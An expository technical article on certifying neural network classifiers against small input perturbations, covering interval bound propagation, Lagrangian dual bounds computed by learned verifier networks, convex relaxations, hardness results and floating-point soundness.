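# Training neural network verifiers for robustness certification without labels

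## Certifying that a classifier withstands small input changes

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each category, and predicts the category with the highest score. Classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures can still misclassify pictures that someone has deliberately altered by amounts too small for a person to notice. Robustness certification means proving that no alteration of a given size changes the prediction for a given picture. The proof relies on an upper limit on how much any wrong category's score can exceed the right category's score, and computing a useful limit for a large network takes a lot of computation.

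In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a second network, the verifier, to do part of this computation. For each picture, the verifier outputs a list of numbers (the dual variables), which a fixed formula turns into a limit. Any choice of these numbers gives a valid limit, but some give a far better one than others. The verifier can therefore be trained to lower the limit, without examples of good proofs.

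### The allowed changes and the violation

Write $x^{\text{nom}}$ for the original picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual adversary may change every pixel at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. The pictures within reach form the set

$$S(x^{\text{nom}}) = \{x : \|x - x^{\text{nom}}\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where the norm picks out the largest change to any single pixel. Geometrically this is a box centred on the original. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, Dvijotham and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.03, roughly 8 steps on the familiar brightness scale from 0 to 255. Other sets are possible. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, limits the sum of the changes instead of the largest one. A picture rotated by a few degrees will usually lie outside either set, so a certificate of this kind does not cover it.

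Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the classifier's raw score, or logit, for category $i$, and let $y$ be the right category. The violation for a wrong category $i$ is the amount by which it beats the right one, and what matters is its worst case over the whole box:

$$v_i^* = \max_{x \in S(x^{\text{nom}})} \; \phi_i(x) - \phi_y(x).$$

If $v_i^*$ is below zero for every wrong category, the classifier is robust at this picture. Checking this takes nine maximisations when there are ten categories. Some papers equivalently compute lower bounds on the margin, which is the violation with its sign reversed. The same set-up works beyond images, for any requirement that some linear function of the outputs stay below a threshold, for instance that a controller never choose a particular unsafe action.

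### Failed attacks and sound bounds

The obvious way to test robustness is to attack the classifier. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the box and repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the violation, moving any that leave the box back to its edge. If PGD finds a positive violation, the classifier is not robust within the box, and anyone can confirm this by running it on the altered picture and seeing the wrong prediction.

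If an attack finds no misclassified image, that is only weak evidence that none exists. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a handwritten "eight" and $\epsilon = 0.1$. They ran 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starting points and found no image that the classifier mislabelled. Exhaustive search then found one in the same box of allowed inputs that the classifier labelled a "two". PGD had reached a local maximum of the violation and missed a higher one.

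In terms of the quantity $v_i^*$, an attack always approaches from below and a proof has to come from above:

$$\text{violation found by an attack} \;\le\; v_i^* \;\le\; \text{sound bound}.$$

A sound bound is at least as large as the violation at every input in the allowed set. When the bound is below zero, $v_i^*$ is below zero too, and every attack on that picture will fail, including attacks not yet invented. When the bound is positive and the attack's best violation is negative, the picture stays undecided.

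Verified error is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets wrong or that can't be proved robust. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per picture, fell back on an easier approximate problem when time ran out, and counted any picture still undecided as an error, so their figures may overstate the true worst-case error. The overstatement can be very large. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a classifier for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, that had been trained on attacked pictures. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, its error under PGD was 4.66%, but the upper bound they could prove on its worst-case error was 100%. The true worst-case error may well have been close to 4.66%, but a bound of 100% doesn't rule out any error rate.

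### ReLU neurons and why exact answers are hard

Most networks in this literature alternate between two steps. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Each neuron then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is therefore linear in each of its two states, on and off.

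The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs switching on and off. If we fix in advance which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network becomes linear, and finding the worst case is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But $k$ undetermined ReLUs can produce up to $2^k$ patterns to check, and the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on small images had 230,000 hidden units.

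Could a cleverer method avoid the enumeration? Probably not in general, because the problem is NP-hard: a method that was fast on every instance would also be fast on a long list of notorious search problems for which nobody has found one. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in earlier proofs of this and gave a construction simple enough to describe here. It starts from 3SAT, the problem of finding true/false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of three-part "or" clauses. Each variable becomes an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer computes

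$$\sum_i \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \;-\; \sum_{\text{clauses}} \text{ReLU}(1 - s_1 - s_2 - s_3),$$

where each $s$ is $x_i$ or $1 - x_i$, depending on whether the clause contains the variable or its negation, and two ReLUs make up each absolute value. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second takes something away unless every clause holds. So the output can reach $n/2$ exactly when the formula has a solution. The inputs form the box around a uniformly grey picture with $\epsilon = 1/2$, which makes this a robustness question in all but name.

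Later results show that the problem remains hard under several restrictions. For example, *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete even for networks four neurons wide.

 

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, found that the hard cases also stay hard after a fixed level of random noise is added to every weight, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied the related question of whether a network's output is ever positive. Naive enumeration has the number of inputs in the exponent of its running time, and they proved that this is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture about the difficulty of 3SAT, is true. All of these results concern the worst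 case. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and many are manageable in practice.

### Interval bound propagation

An upper bound on $v_i^*$ is much easier to get than its exact value. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. At the input these are $x^{\text{nom}} - \epsilon$ and $x^{\text{nom}} + \epsilon$. For an affine layer it is convenient to switch to the centre $\mu = (u+l)/2$ and the radius $r = (u-l)/2$ of each interval:

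$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r, \qquad l' = \mu' - r', \qquad u' = \mu' + r',$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. For a ReLU layer, which never reverses the order of two numbers, the limits just pass through:

$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u).$$

At the output layer, the upper limit of the wrong category's score minus the lower limit of the right category's score is a sound upper bound on the violation. Gowal and colleagues tighten this bound with almost no extra computation by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction, which prevents the bound from using different values of the same hidden neuron for the two scores. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

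A tiny network from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, shows what the low price buys. It has two inputs between −2 and 2, two ReLU neurons $a = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $b = \max(0, -x_1 - x_2)$, and the output $y = -a - b$. The claim to prove is that $y$ stays above −5, so the violation is $-5 - y$. IBP gives:

$$x_1 + x_2 \in [-4, 4], \quad -x_1 - x_2 \in [-4, 4] \;\Rightarrow\; a, b \in [0, 4]$$
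$$y \in [-8, 0] \;\Rightarrow\; -5 - y \le 3$$

The bound is positive, so IBP cannot prove the claim, even though it is true. The two neurons receive opposite inputs and can never both be on, so $y$ never drops below −4 and the true worst violation is −1. IBP's bound is loose because it combines each neuron's worst value without accounting for their shared inputs. In deep networks this looseness accumulates from layer to layer, which is why much of the field works on tighter relaxations and some researchers train classifiers specifically to have tight interval bounds.

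### Complete and incomplete verifiers

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls a verification algorithm sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm reports that it does. A complete algorithm also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. IBP on its own is sound but incomplete. PGD can refute robustness but never establish it.

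Branch and bound turns an incomplete method into a complete one. Bunel and colleagues' general procedure bounds the problem and, if the bound does not decide it, splits the problem in two and bounds each part. A split can cut the input box in half, or it can fix one undetermined ReLU as on in one part and off in the other. Parts with a bound below zero are finished. The procedure keeps splitting the rest until every part is settled or it finds a real counterexample. In the tiny network above, a single split is enough. Where $x_1 + x_2$ is at least zero, $b$ is zero and $y$ is at least −4. The other half is the mirror image, and both halves have a bound of −1. The number of parts can double with each further split, so a better bound at each step saves a great deal of work.

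Current software combines all of these methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, α,β-CROWN, which typically begins with a PGD attack, then tries one pass of bounds tighter than IBP's, and only then starts branch and bound. If the time budget runs out first, the answer is "unknown", so a complete algorithm with a deadline is incomplete in practice. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2026, but it still ran out of time on some cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of six classifiers trained to be certifiable, the program left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided with 1,000 seconds per picture. On the worst of the six, a CIFAR-10 network at $\epsilon = 2/255$, it proved 60.28%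 of test pictures robust and timed out on another 14.33%. The verified error of that network therefore depends partly on the verifier used.

A verifier whose method has been proven sound can still give wrong results, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which can come out as 0 in double precision. The result of a sum can also depend on the order of its terms. Bugs are another source of error. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN had one, and an early prototype had 955. Ladner and colleagues now include test problems with known answers, some with counterexamples hidden where PGD is unlikely to find them.

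### What the verifier network outputs, and which labels it needs

The verifier network in robustness certification outputs dual variables, which anyone who has the classifier and the picture can use to recompute the bound without trusting the network. Bad training can therefore make the bound loose but, apart from rounding error, cannot make it false. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that even if the network outputs only zeros, its bound is equivalent to that of simple bound propagation. The term has a different meaning in research on language models, where a "verifier" is often a model that grades another model's answers, and its grade can be wrong.

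The class label of a picture is its correct category, such as "8" for a digit. It determines which score must stay highest, and the verifier network of Dvijotham and colleagues takes it as an input. Bollig instead uses the classifier's own prediction, defining robustness as a prediction that stays the same throughout the set, whether or not it is correct. Verified error still requires the true category because it counts mistakes on unaltered pictures.

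A solver label is a solver's answer that a network is trained to imitate. For example, one could run a slow optimiser on thousands of images, store the best dual variables for each, and train the network to reproduce them. The best neuron to split, found by trying many candidates during branch and bound, is also a solver label. Producing each label requires the computation that the trained network is meant to replace. Here, training without labels means training without solver labels. The bound itself is the training loss, and reducing it is an improvement even when its lowest possible value is unknown.

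## The dual objective and what its value measures

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues derived the formula that turns dual variables into a limit on the violation. They used Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique for hard optimisation problems that replaces some of a problem's constraints with terms in the objective. Each term is the amount by which a candidate solution breaks the constraint, multiplied by a dual variable, also called a multiplier.

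### From pictures to activations

The worst-case violation $v_i^*$ is a maximum over pictures. It is also a maximum over complete records of the classifier at work, where a record lists the picture and the value of every neuron and has to obey the network's equations. Write $x_0$ for the picture, $z_k$ for the values that enter the neurons of hidden layer $k$ (the pre-activations), $x_{k+1}$ for the values that leave them, and $h$ for the activation function, such as ReLU. With $K$ hidden layers, and notation slightly simplified from the original, the problem is

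$$\max \; q^\top x_K + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 \in S(x^{\text{nom}}), \quad z_k = W_k x_k + b_k, \quad x_{k+1} = h(z_k),$$

for $k = 0, \dots, K-1$. The objective is the violation. Both scores in it are affine functions of the last hidden layer, so $q$ is the difference between two rows of the final weight matrix and $d$ is the difference between two biases. Nothing has become easier yet: the maximum is exactly $v_i^*$, and finding it is still NP-hard.

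The equations are what make the problem hard, because they tie every layer to the one before. Dvijotham and colleagues give each equation a multiplier, which may be any real number, and move the equation into the objective. The result is called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L} = q^\top x_K + d + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mu_k^\top \left(z_k - W_k x_k - b_k\right) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lambda_k^\top \left(x_{k+1} - h(z_k)\right).$$

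The relaxed problem maximises $\mathcal{L}$ over all the $x_k$ and $z_k$ as if they were unrelated, so a neuron's output need not match its input. The multipliers determine how much any mismatch adds to or subtracts from the objective.

The relaxed problem keeps the limits $l$ and $u$ from interval bound propagation as constraints. They are redundant in the original problem, since every real run of the network satisfies them, but the relaxed problem needs them. Without them, the part of $\mathcal{L}$ that depends on a single ReLU's input, $\mu z - \lambda \max(0, z)$, could grow without limit unless $0 \le \mu \le \lambda$, so only multipliers that satisfy this condition would be useful. With them, every choice of multipliers gives a finite value. In the paper on training verifiers, Dvijotham and colleagues say the whole approach requires this, because a neural network's outputs are approximate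 and could not reliably satisfy exact constraints on the dual variables.

### One small problem per neuron

For fixed multipliers, $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum of terms that each involve only one neuron's input, one neuron's output, or the input image, so one can maximise each term separately and add the results.

Take the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron that may be on or off, so that $l < 0 < u$. As $z$ varies, $\mu z - \lambda \max(0, z)$ traces two straight lines that meet at zero. Its maximum lies at one end of the interval or at the bend:

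$$\max_{l \le z \le u} \; \mu z - \lambda \max(0, z) \;=\; \max\left(\mu l,\; 0,\; (\mu - \lambda)\,u\right).$$

If the limits show that the neuron is always on or always off, there is no bend, and the maximum is at one of the two ends.

The outputs of each hidden layer enter $\mathcal{L}$ linearly, with coefficients $s_k = \lambda_{k-1} - W_k^\top \mu_k$, or $s_K = \lambda_{K-1} + q$ for the last hidden layer. The maximum is at a neuron's upper limit if its coefficient is positive and at its lower limit if the coefficient is negative.

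The picture also enters linearly. Over the box of allowed changes, its term has the maximum

$$-\mu_0^\top W_0\, x^{\text{nom}} + \epsilon \,\|W_0^\top \mu_0\|_1,$$

where the norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. Every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the term.

Adding these maxima to the constant $d - \sum_k \mu_k^\top b_k$ gives the dual objective, $g(\lambda, \mu)$. Computing it takes one multiplication by each transposed weight matrix and a few comparisons per neuron, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the network.

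The method also works for activations other than ReLU and input sets other than boxes. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, the maximum of $\mu z - \lambda h(z)$ lies at an end of the interval or at one of at most two points where the expression's slope is zero, and Dvijotham and colleagues give those points in closed form. For an activation without such a formula, they cut the interval into short pieces and bound $\mu z$ and $-\lambda h(z)$ separately on each piece. This overestimates the maximum slightly, which is safe. Taking the largest value on a grid of points would not be safe, because the true maximum could lie between two of them. A different set of allowed inputs changes only the picture's term. For example, if an adversary may alter at most $m$ pixels, the term sums only the $m$ largest absolute values instead of all of them.

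### Why any multipliers give a valid bound

Take any allowed picture, run the classifier on it, and write down the value of every neuron. This record satisfies all the equations, so every bracket in the two sums of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero, and $\mathcal{L}$ equals the picture's actual violation whatever the multipliers are. The record also lies within the limits, because interval bound propagation is sound. It is therefore one of the candidates in the relaxed problem, whose maximum must be at least as large:

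$$\text{violation at any allowed picture} \;=\; \mathcal{L}(\text{its record}) \;\le\; \max \mathcal{L} \;=\; g(\lambda, \mu).$$

This property is called weak duality. Its proof does not depend on how the multipliers were chosen, so they could come from an optimiser, an untrained network or a random number generator.

The dual objective is also convex. For one fixed record, $\mathcal{L}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the multipliers. The dual objective is the maximum of these functions over all records, and a maximum of such functions is always convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. An optimiser can start from any multipliers and stop at any step, and the value it has reached is a valid bound. For a fixed classifier, this makes choosing multipliers much easier than searching for an attack, where gradient methods do get stuck. Convexity in the multipliers does not make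 training a verifier network convex, because the multipliers are then a complicated function of the network's weights.

### A worked example

Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x).$$

Doubling a number before a ReLU gives the same result as doubling it after, so $y$ is zero for every input, and in particular never above zero. The question is how much of this we can prove with the dual objective.

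The network has two neurons. Their inputs are $z_1 = x$, with limits −1 and 1, and $z_2 = 2x$, with limits −2 and 2. Give the equations for $z_1$ and $z_2$ the multipliers $t_1$ and $t_2$. The neurons' outputs enter $y$ with the weights $q = (2, -1)$, and setting their multipliers to $\lambda = -q = (-2, 1)$ makes the coefficients of those outputs vanish. Three terms remain:

$$g(t_1, t_2) = \max(-t_1,\, 0,\, t_1 + 2) + \max(-2t_2,\, 0,\, 2t_2 - 2) + |t_1 + 2t_2|.$$

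The two maxima come from the two neurons, and the absolute value comes from the input. Here are four choices of multipliers:

| $(t_1, t_2)$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Input | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (−0.8, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| (−1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four bounds are valid because $y$ never exceeds 0. Setting the multipliers to zero gives 2, the same bound as interval bound propagation. Interval bound propagation gets this from the first neuron's output being at most 1 and the second's being at least 0, so the bound is $2 \cdot 1 - 0 = 2$. The badly chosen multipliers in the first row give a weaker bound. So although any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, a poorly trained verifier network could produce weaker bounds than interval bound propagation alone.

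No values of $t_1$ and $t_2$ give less than 1. The first neuron's term is at least $-t_1$ and at least $t_1 + 2$, so it is at least their average, which is 1. The other two terms are never negative.

### Relaxation gap and optimisation gap

Suppose a verifier network outputs (−0.8, 0.5). Its bound of 1.4 is the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{1.4}_{\text{bound}} \;=\; \underbrace{0}_{\text{true worst case}} \;+\; \underbrace{1}_{\text{relaxation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.4}_{\text{optimisation gap}}.$$

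The relaxation gap is the distance from the true worst case to the best bound that any multipliers give. The optimisation gap is the distance from that best bound to the one given by the verifier's multipliers. Better training can remove the optimisation gap but has no effect on the relaxation gap.

These multipliers aren't the best, but they are enough to prove the claim that $y$ is at most 1.5. The violation is $y - 1.5$, and the bound on it is $1.4 - 1.5 = -0.1$, which is below zero. Interval bound propagation gives a bound of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which leaves the claim undecided. A verifier only needs to find a point where the dual objective is below zero, not its minimum.

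The claim that $y$ is at most 0.5 is also true, by a wide margin. But the best available bound on its violation is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so no choice of $t_1$ and $t_2$ proves it. Letting the other two multipliers vary would not help either. This can be seen from two records in which $x = 0$, the second neuron has input and output 0, and the first neuron has output ½. The first neuron's input is 1 in one record and −1 in the other. Its input is therefore off by +1 in the first record and −1 in the second, and its output is off by −½ and +½. These errors average to zero, so the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over the two records is $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} - 0 = 1$ whatever the multipliers are, and the maximum is at least 1. Each equation has only one multiplier, which cannot penalise errors in both directions.

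In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) let the multipliers be functions of a neuron's value instead of fixed numbers, and prove that the best such functions eliminate the relaxation gap. In the example, replacing $t_1 z_1$ with $-2\,\text{ReLU}(z_1)$ and $t_2 z_2$ with $\text{ReLU}(z_2)$ makes both neurons' terms zero. The input's term becomes the maximum of $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x)$, which is the original problem. It is therefore as hard to solve as before, as it must be if the problem is NP-hard. Berrada and colleagues therefore restrict the functions to families that keep the terms manageable.

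Splitting the problem can also close the gap. On the half where $x$ is at least zero, both neurons are always on, and the multipliers (−2, 1) give a bound of exactly 0. On the other half, both are always off, and (0, 0) gives 0. So with one split, branch and bound proves that $y$ is at most 0.5. It still needs good multipliers, because the interval bound on the first half remains 2.

The relaxation gap also depends on the limits. If the limits on $z_1$ were −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, they would still be correct, but the best bound would rise from 1 to 2. Interval limits loosen from layer to layer, so Dvijotham and colleagues suggest applying the dual bound to the hidden neurons too. This means treating one neuron's value as the quantity to maximise, using the result as a tighter limit, and computing the final bound again. Each extra computation can also stop early, because its value is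 a valid bound at any point. Other relaxations narrow the gap but usually require more computation per picture.

### What a positive value does not show

A positive bound neither proves nor disproves the property. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) make this point about incomplete methods in general in *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks*. For example, no input violates the claim that $y$ is at most 0.5, but the bound is positive for every choice of multipliers.

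The record behind a positive bound may not even point towards an attack. At (−0.8, 0.5), the relaxed maximum sets $x = -1$, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, but when $x$ is −1, the real network has $z_1 = -1$ and $z_2 = -2$. No input can produce the record that gives the bound of 1.4. Feeding −1 into the network gives an output of 0, as does every other input.

One has to compare a bound with an attack to learn how loose the bound is. The distance between the two is the sum of the relaxation gap, the optimisation gap and the attack's shortfall from the true worst case. The comparison alone doesn't show how much each contributes, but if the distance is small, all three must be small. Dvijotham and colleagues found a small distance for MNIST classifiers with sigmoid activations. With 300 seconds for each pair of image and wrong class, their upper bound on the error rate nearly matched the error rate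 under attack for changes of up to two brightness steps per pixel.

The bound is a difference between two scores on an arbitrary scale, not a probability of failure. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes both the violation and the best bound ten times as large. A bound of 1.4 for one classifier and 0.3 for another therefore does not show that the second is safer. The bound also does not depend on how likely each input is. If $x$ were drawn at random from the interval, $y$ would exceed 0.5 with probability zero, yet the best bound on the violation would still be 0.5. Only a bound below zero directly implies anything about probability. It means that no input in the box breaks the claim, so the probability of a failure inside the box is zero under any distribution.

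Statements about probabilities need a different dual, and Berrada and colleagues designed functional multipliers for this purpose. The unknown at each layer is a probability distribution over the neurons' values, and the equations link one layer's distribution to the next. This covers noisy inputs and networks with random weights. For one random-weight network trained on MNIST, they raised the share of test images certified as robust from 60.2% with earlier methods to 74.6%. That guarantee concerns the average of the network's random outputs, which an ordinary worst-case bound does not describe well.

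### Floating-point arithmetic

Weak duality, like other soundness proofs, assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding occurs in both the certifier's calculation and the classifier being certified.

The certifier's calculation is easier to repair. Rounding errors in the multipliers don't invalidate the bound, because the rounded multipliers are themselves a valid choice. In the worked example, changing one of the matching values from −2 to −1.99 raises the best row's bound from 1 to 1.01, because the first neuron's output now has a coefficient of 0.01 and an upper limit of 1. Only the final evaluation of $g$ has to guard against rounding error. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, by Steffy and Wolter, describes the corresponding method for linear programs, which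 Neumaier and Shcherbina published in 2004. If every variable has finite limits, the method corrects an approximate dual solution so that it gives a valid bound, then calculates that bound in floating-point arithmetic with directed rounding, which always rounds towards the safe side. For the dual objective, this means rounding every sum upwards and the neurons' limits outwards.

Certifiers that skip this step can fail badly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example for another kind of certifier, which bounds how quickly a network's scores can change with its input. The example network has one input and two very small weights of opposite sign, so its prediction flips when the input crosses zero. An existing certifier rounded the sensitivity of the scores down to exactly 0, which would make the network robust everywhere, whereas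 a safe bound is about $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$. The most cautious remedy is to avoid floating-point numbers altogether. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a program that re-checks a verifier's proofs in arbitrary-precision arithmetic, though it is slower than the floating-point checker it would replace.

Rounding in the classifier is harder to deal with, because even a perfectly calculated bound holds only for the network as defined over the real numbers, and the deployed program computes something slightly different. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into an attack. They changed the brightness of a picture until a complete verifier only just certified it, found the picture in the box with the smallest margin, and then made random changes of around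 $10^{-7}$ to its pixels. Accumulated rounding makes the scores move erratically under changes of this size, and some of the changes pushed the prediction to another category. This produced a pair of pictures that refuted the certificate. Different implementations of the same network, on a CPU or GPU, needed different pictures.

Such cases lie extremely close to the decision boundary, and the annual verification competition now has a rule for them. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance, so a tool could be credited with refuting a property that another tool had correctly proved. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input of a counterexample to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output misses the specification by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers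 do not use the result to penalise a tool that proved the property.

The danger from rounding seems to be small for an ordinary network. Murray looked for false certificates from the formally verified certifier of 2025, on three image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The search found some, but only for changes with a total length between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It found none at the standard sizes of change with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. Most images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding error. Similarly, the bound of −0.1 in the worked example is safe from rounding in a network of two neurons, but a bound of $-10^{-9}$ for a large 32-bit network would not be.

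Someone can build a network that exploits rounding errors to deceive a verifier. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered classifier was still right on 98.33% of test pictures, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000, but Murray found real counterexamples for 24 of those. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks with hidden neurons that detect the precision of the arithmetic and switch on a backdoor. One of these networks classifies 98.11% of MNIST test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier tested, including versions of β-CROWN, missed at least one such backdoor.

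A sound certificate for the deployed classifier therefore has to account for the classifier's rounding. For a dual bound, it would be enough to find a number $\delta$ that limits how much rounding can change the difference between two scores anywhere in the box, and to require $g < -\delta$ instead of $g < 0$. Murray's certifier makes this kind of allowance. In 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance had little effect on the share of images certified for five of six classifiers, but it lowered the share for CIFAR-10 by 27.2 percentage points. In 64-bit arithmetic, it didn't lower the share for any of the image classifiers. Most verifiers make no such allowance. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the many that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

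## Convex relaxations and solving the dual afresh for each input

The standard way to find good multipliers is to run an optimiser separately for every image and every wrong class. A trained verifier network is useful only if it gives a similar bound in less time than the optimiser, or a better bound in the same time. The best bound either method can reach depends on the relaxation.

### The box, the two lines and the triangle

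Take a single ReLU neuron with input $z$ and output $a = \max(0, z)$, and suppose its limits $l < 0 < u$ leave open whether it is on or off. The graph of $a$ against $z$ is a bent line, which is not a convex set. A convex relaxation replaces it with a convex region that contains it. Three regions are common:

| Region | Inequalities | Area for $l = -1$, $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | $l \le z \le u$, $\;0 \le a \le u$ | 2 |
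| Two lines | $\alpha z \le a \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$, with $0 \le \alpha \le 1$ | 1 |
| Triangle | $a \ge 0$, $\;a \ge z$, $\;a \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l)$ | ½ |

Interval bound propagation uses the box, which ignores any connection between a neuron's input and its output. The other two regions share an upper line, which joins the two ends of the graph. The triangle, which Ehlers introduced in 2017, is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter.

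The two-line region has half the area of the box in this example, but it extends outside the box when $\alpha$ is positive, because the lower line drops below zero for negative inputs. For inputs between −1 and 1, the box gives an upper bound of 0 on $-a$, while a lower line with slope 1 gives an upper bound of 1. Verifiers therefore often compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

Bounding each neuron with two lines is popular because the violation can then be bounded by substitution. The method starts with the violation as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each output that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs, and so of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating this back to the picture takes one backward pass and gives a linear function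 of the pixels, whose maximum over the box of allowed pictures has a simple formula. CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, works this way and sets the slope $\alpha$ to 1 if $u$ is at least $-l$ and to 0 otherwise.

On the tiny network with outputs $a$ and $b$ and violation $a + b - 5$, this gives the true worst case of −1, while interval bound propagation gave a bound of 3. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$, which lies between −4 and 4. The upper lines are $a \le (s+4)/2$ and $b \le (4-s)/2$. Their sum is 4 for every $s$, so the violation is at most −1.

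The slope matters in the other worked example, $y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x)$. The first neuron has a positive weight and gets the upper line $(x+1)/2$. The second has a negative weight and gets the lower line $2\alpha x$. Together they give

$$y \;\le\; x + 1 - 2\alpha x \;\le\; 1 + |1 - 2\alpha|.$$

Lower lines with slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of 2, no better than intervals, while a slope of ½ gives 1. The triangle relaxation keeps both $a \ge 0$ and $a \ge z$, so its bound can't be found by substitution alone and requires solving a linear program, whose optimum here is also 1.

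### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The best multipliers in the dual objective also gave 1. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains why. It proves that the best value of that dual objective always equals the optimum of the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately, even though the dual objective starts from the exact, non-convex problem. For ReLU networks, this relaxation is the triangle program. The theorem also covers sigmoids and several other activations.

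To find out how much this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle program exactly, including separate linear programs for the limits of every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. Here are the results for two small MNIST classifiers at $\epsilon = 0.1$:

| How the classifier was trained | Error under PGD | Verified error, exact solver | Verified error, triangle optimum | Verified error, one backward pass |
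|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked pictures | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To have a good relaxed bound | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver had an hour per problem and did not finish every problem for the first classifier, so that classifier's true worst-case error is between 16.25% and 34.37%. Perfect optimisation lowers its verified error by about 10 percentage points, and the relaxation gap accounts for at least another 27. A perfectly trained verifier network that used this relaxation could therefore lower verified error by at most about 10 points compared with a single backward pass. The second classifier has a much smaller relaxation gap because its training included a relaxed bound.

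Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest $\epsilon$ at which they could certify individual images. For MNIST classifiers trained normally or on adversarial images, the smallest $\epsilon$ at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified $\epsilon$. They could test only ten images per dataset, but the triangle optimum left a large gap for all of these classifiers.

### Relaxations that link neurons

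In the doubling example, the triangles allow the first neuron to output ½ while the second outputs 0, although in the real network the second output is always twice the first. Adding the inequality $a_2 \ge 2a_1$ brings the bound down to 0.

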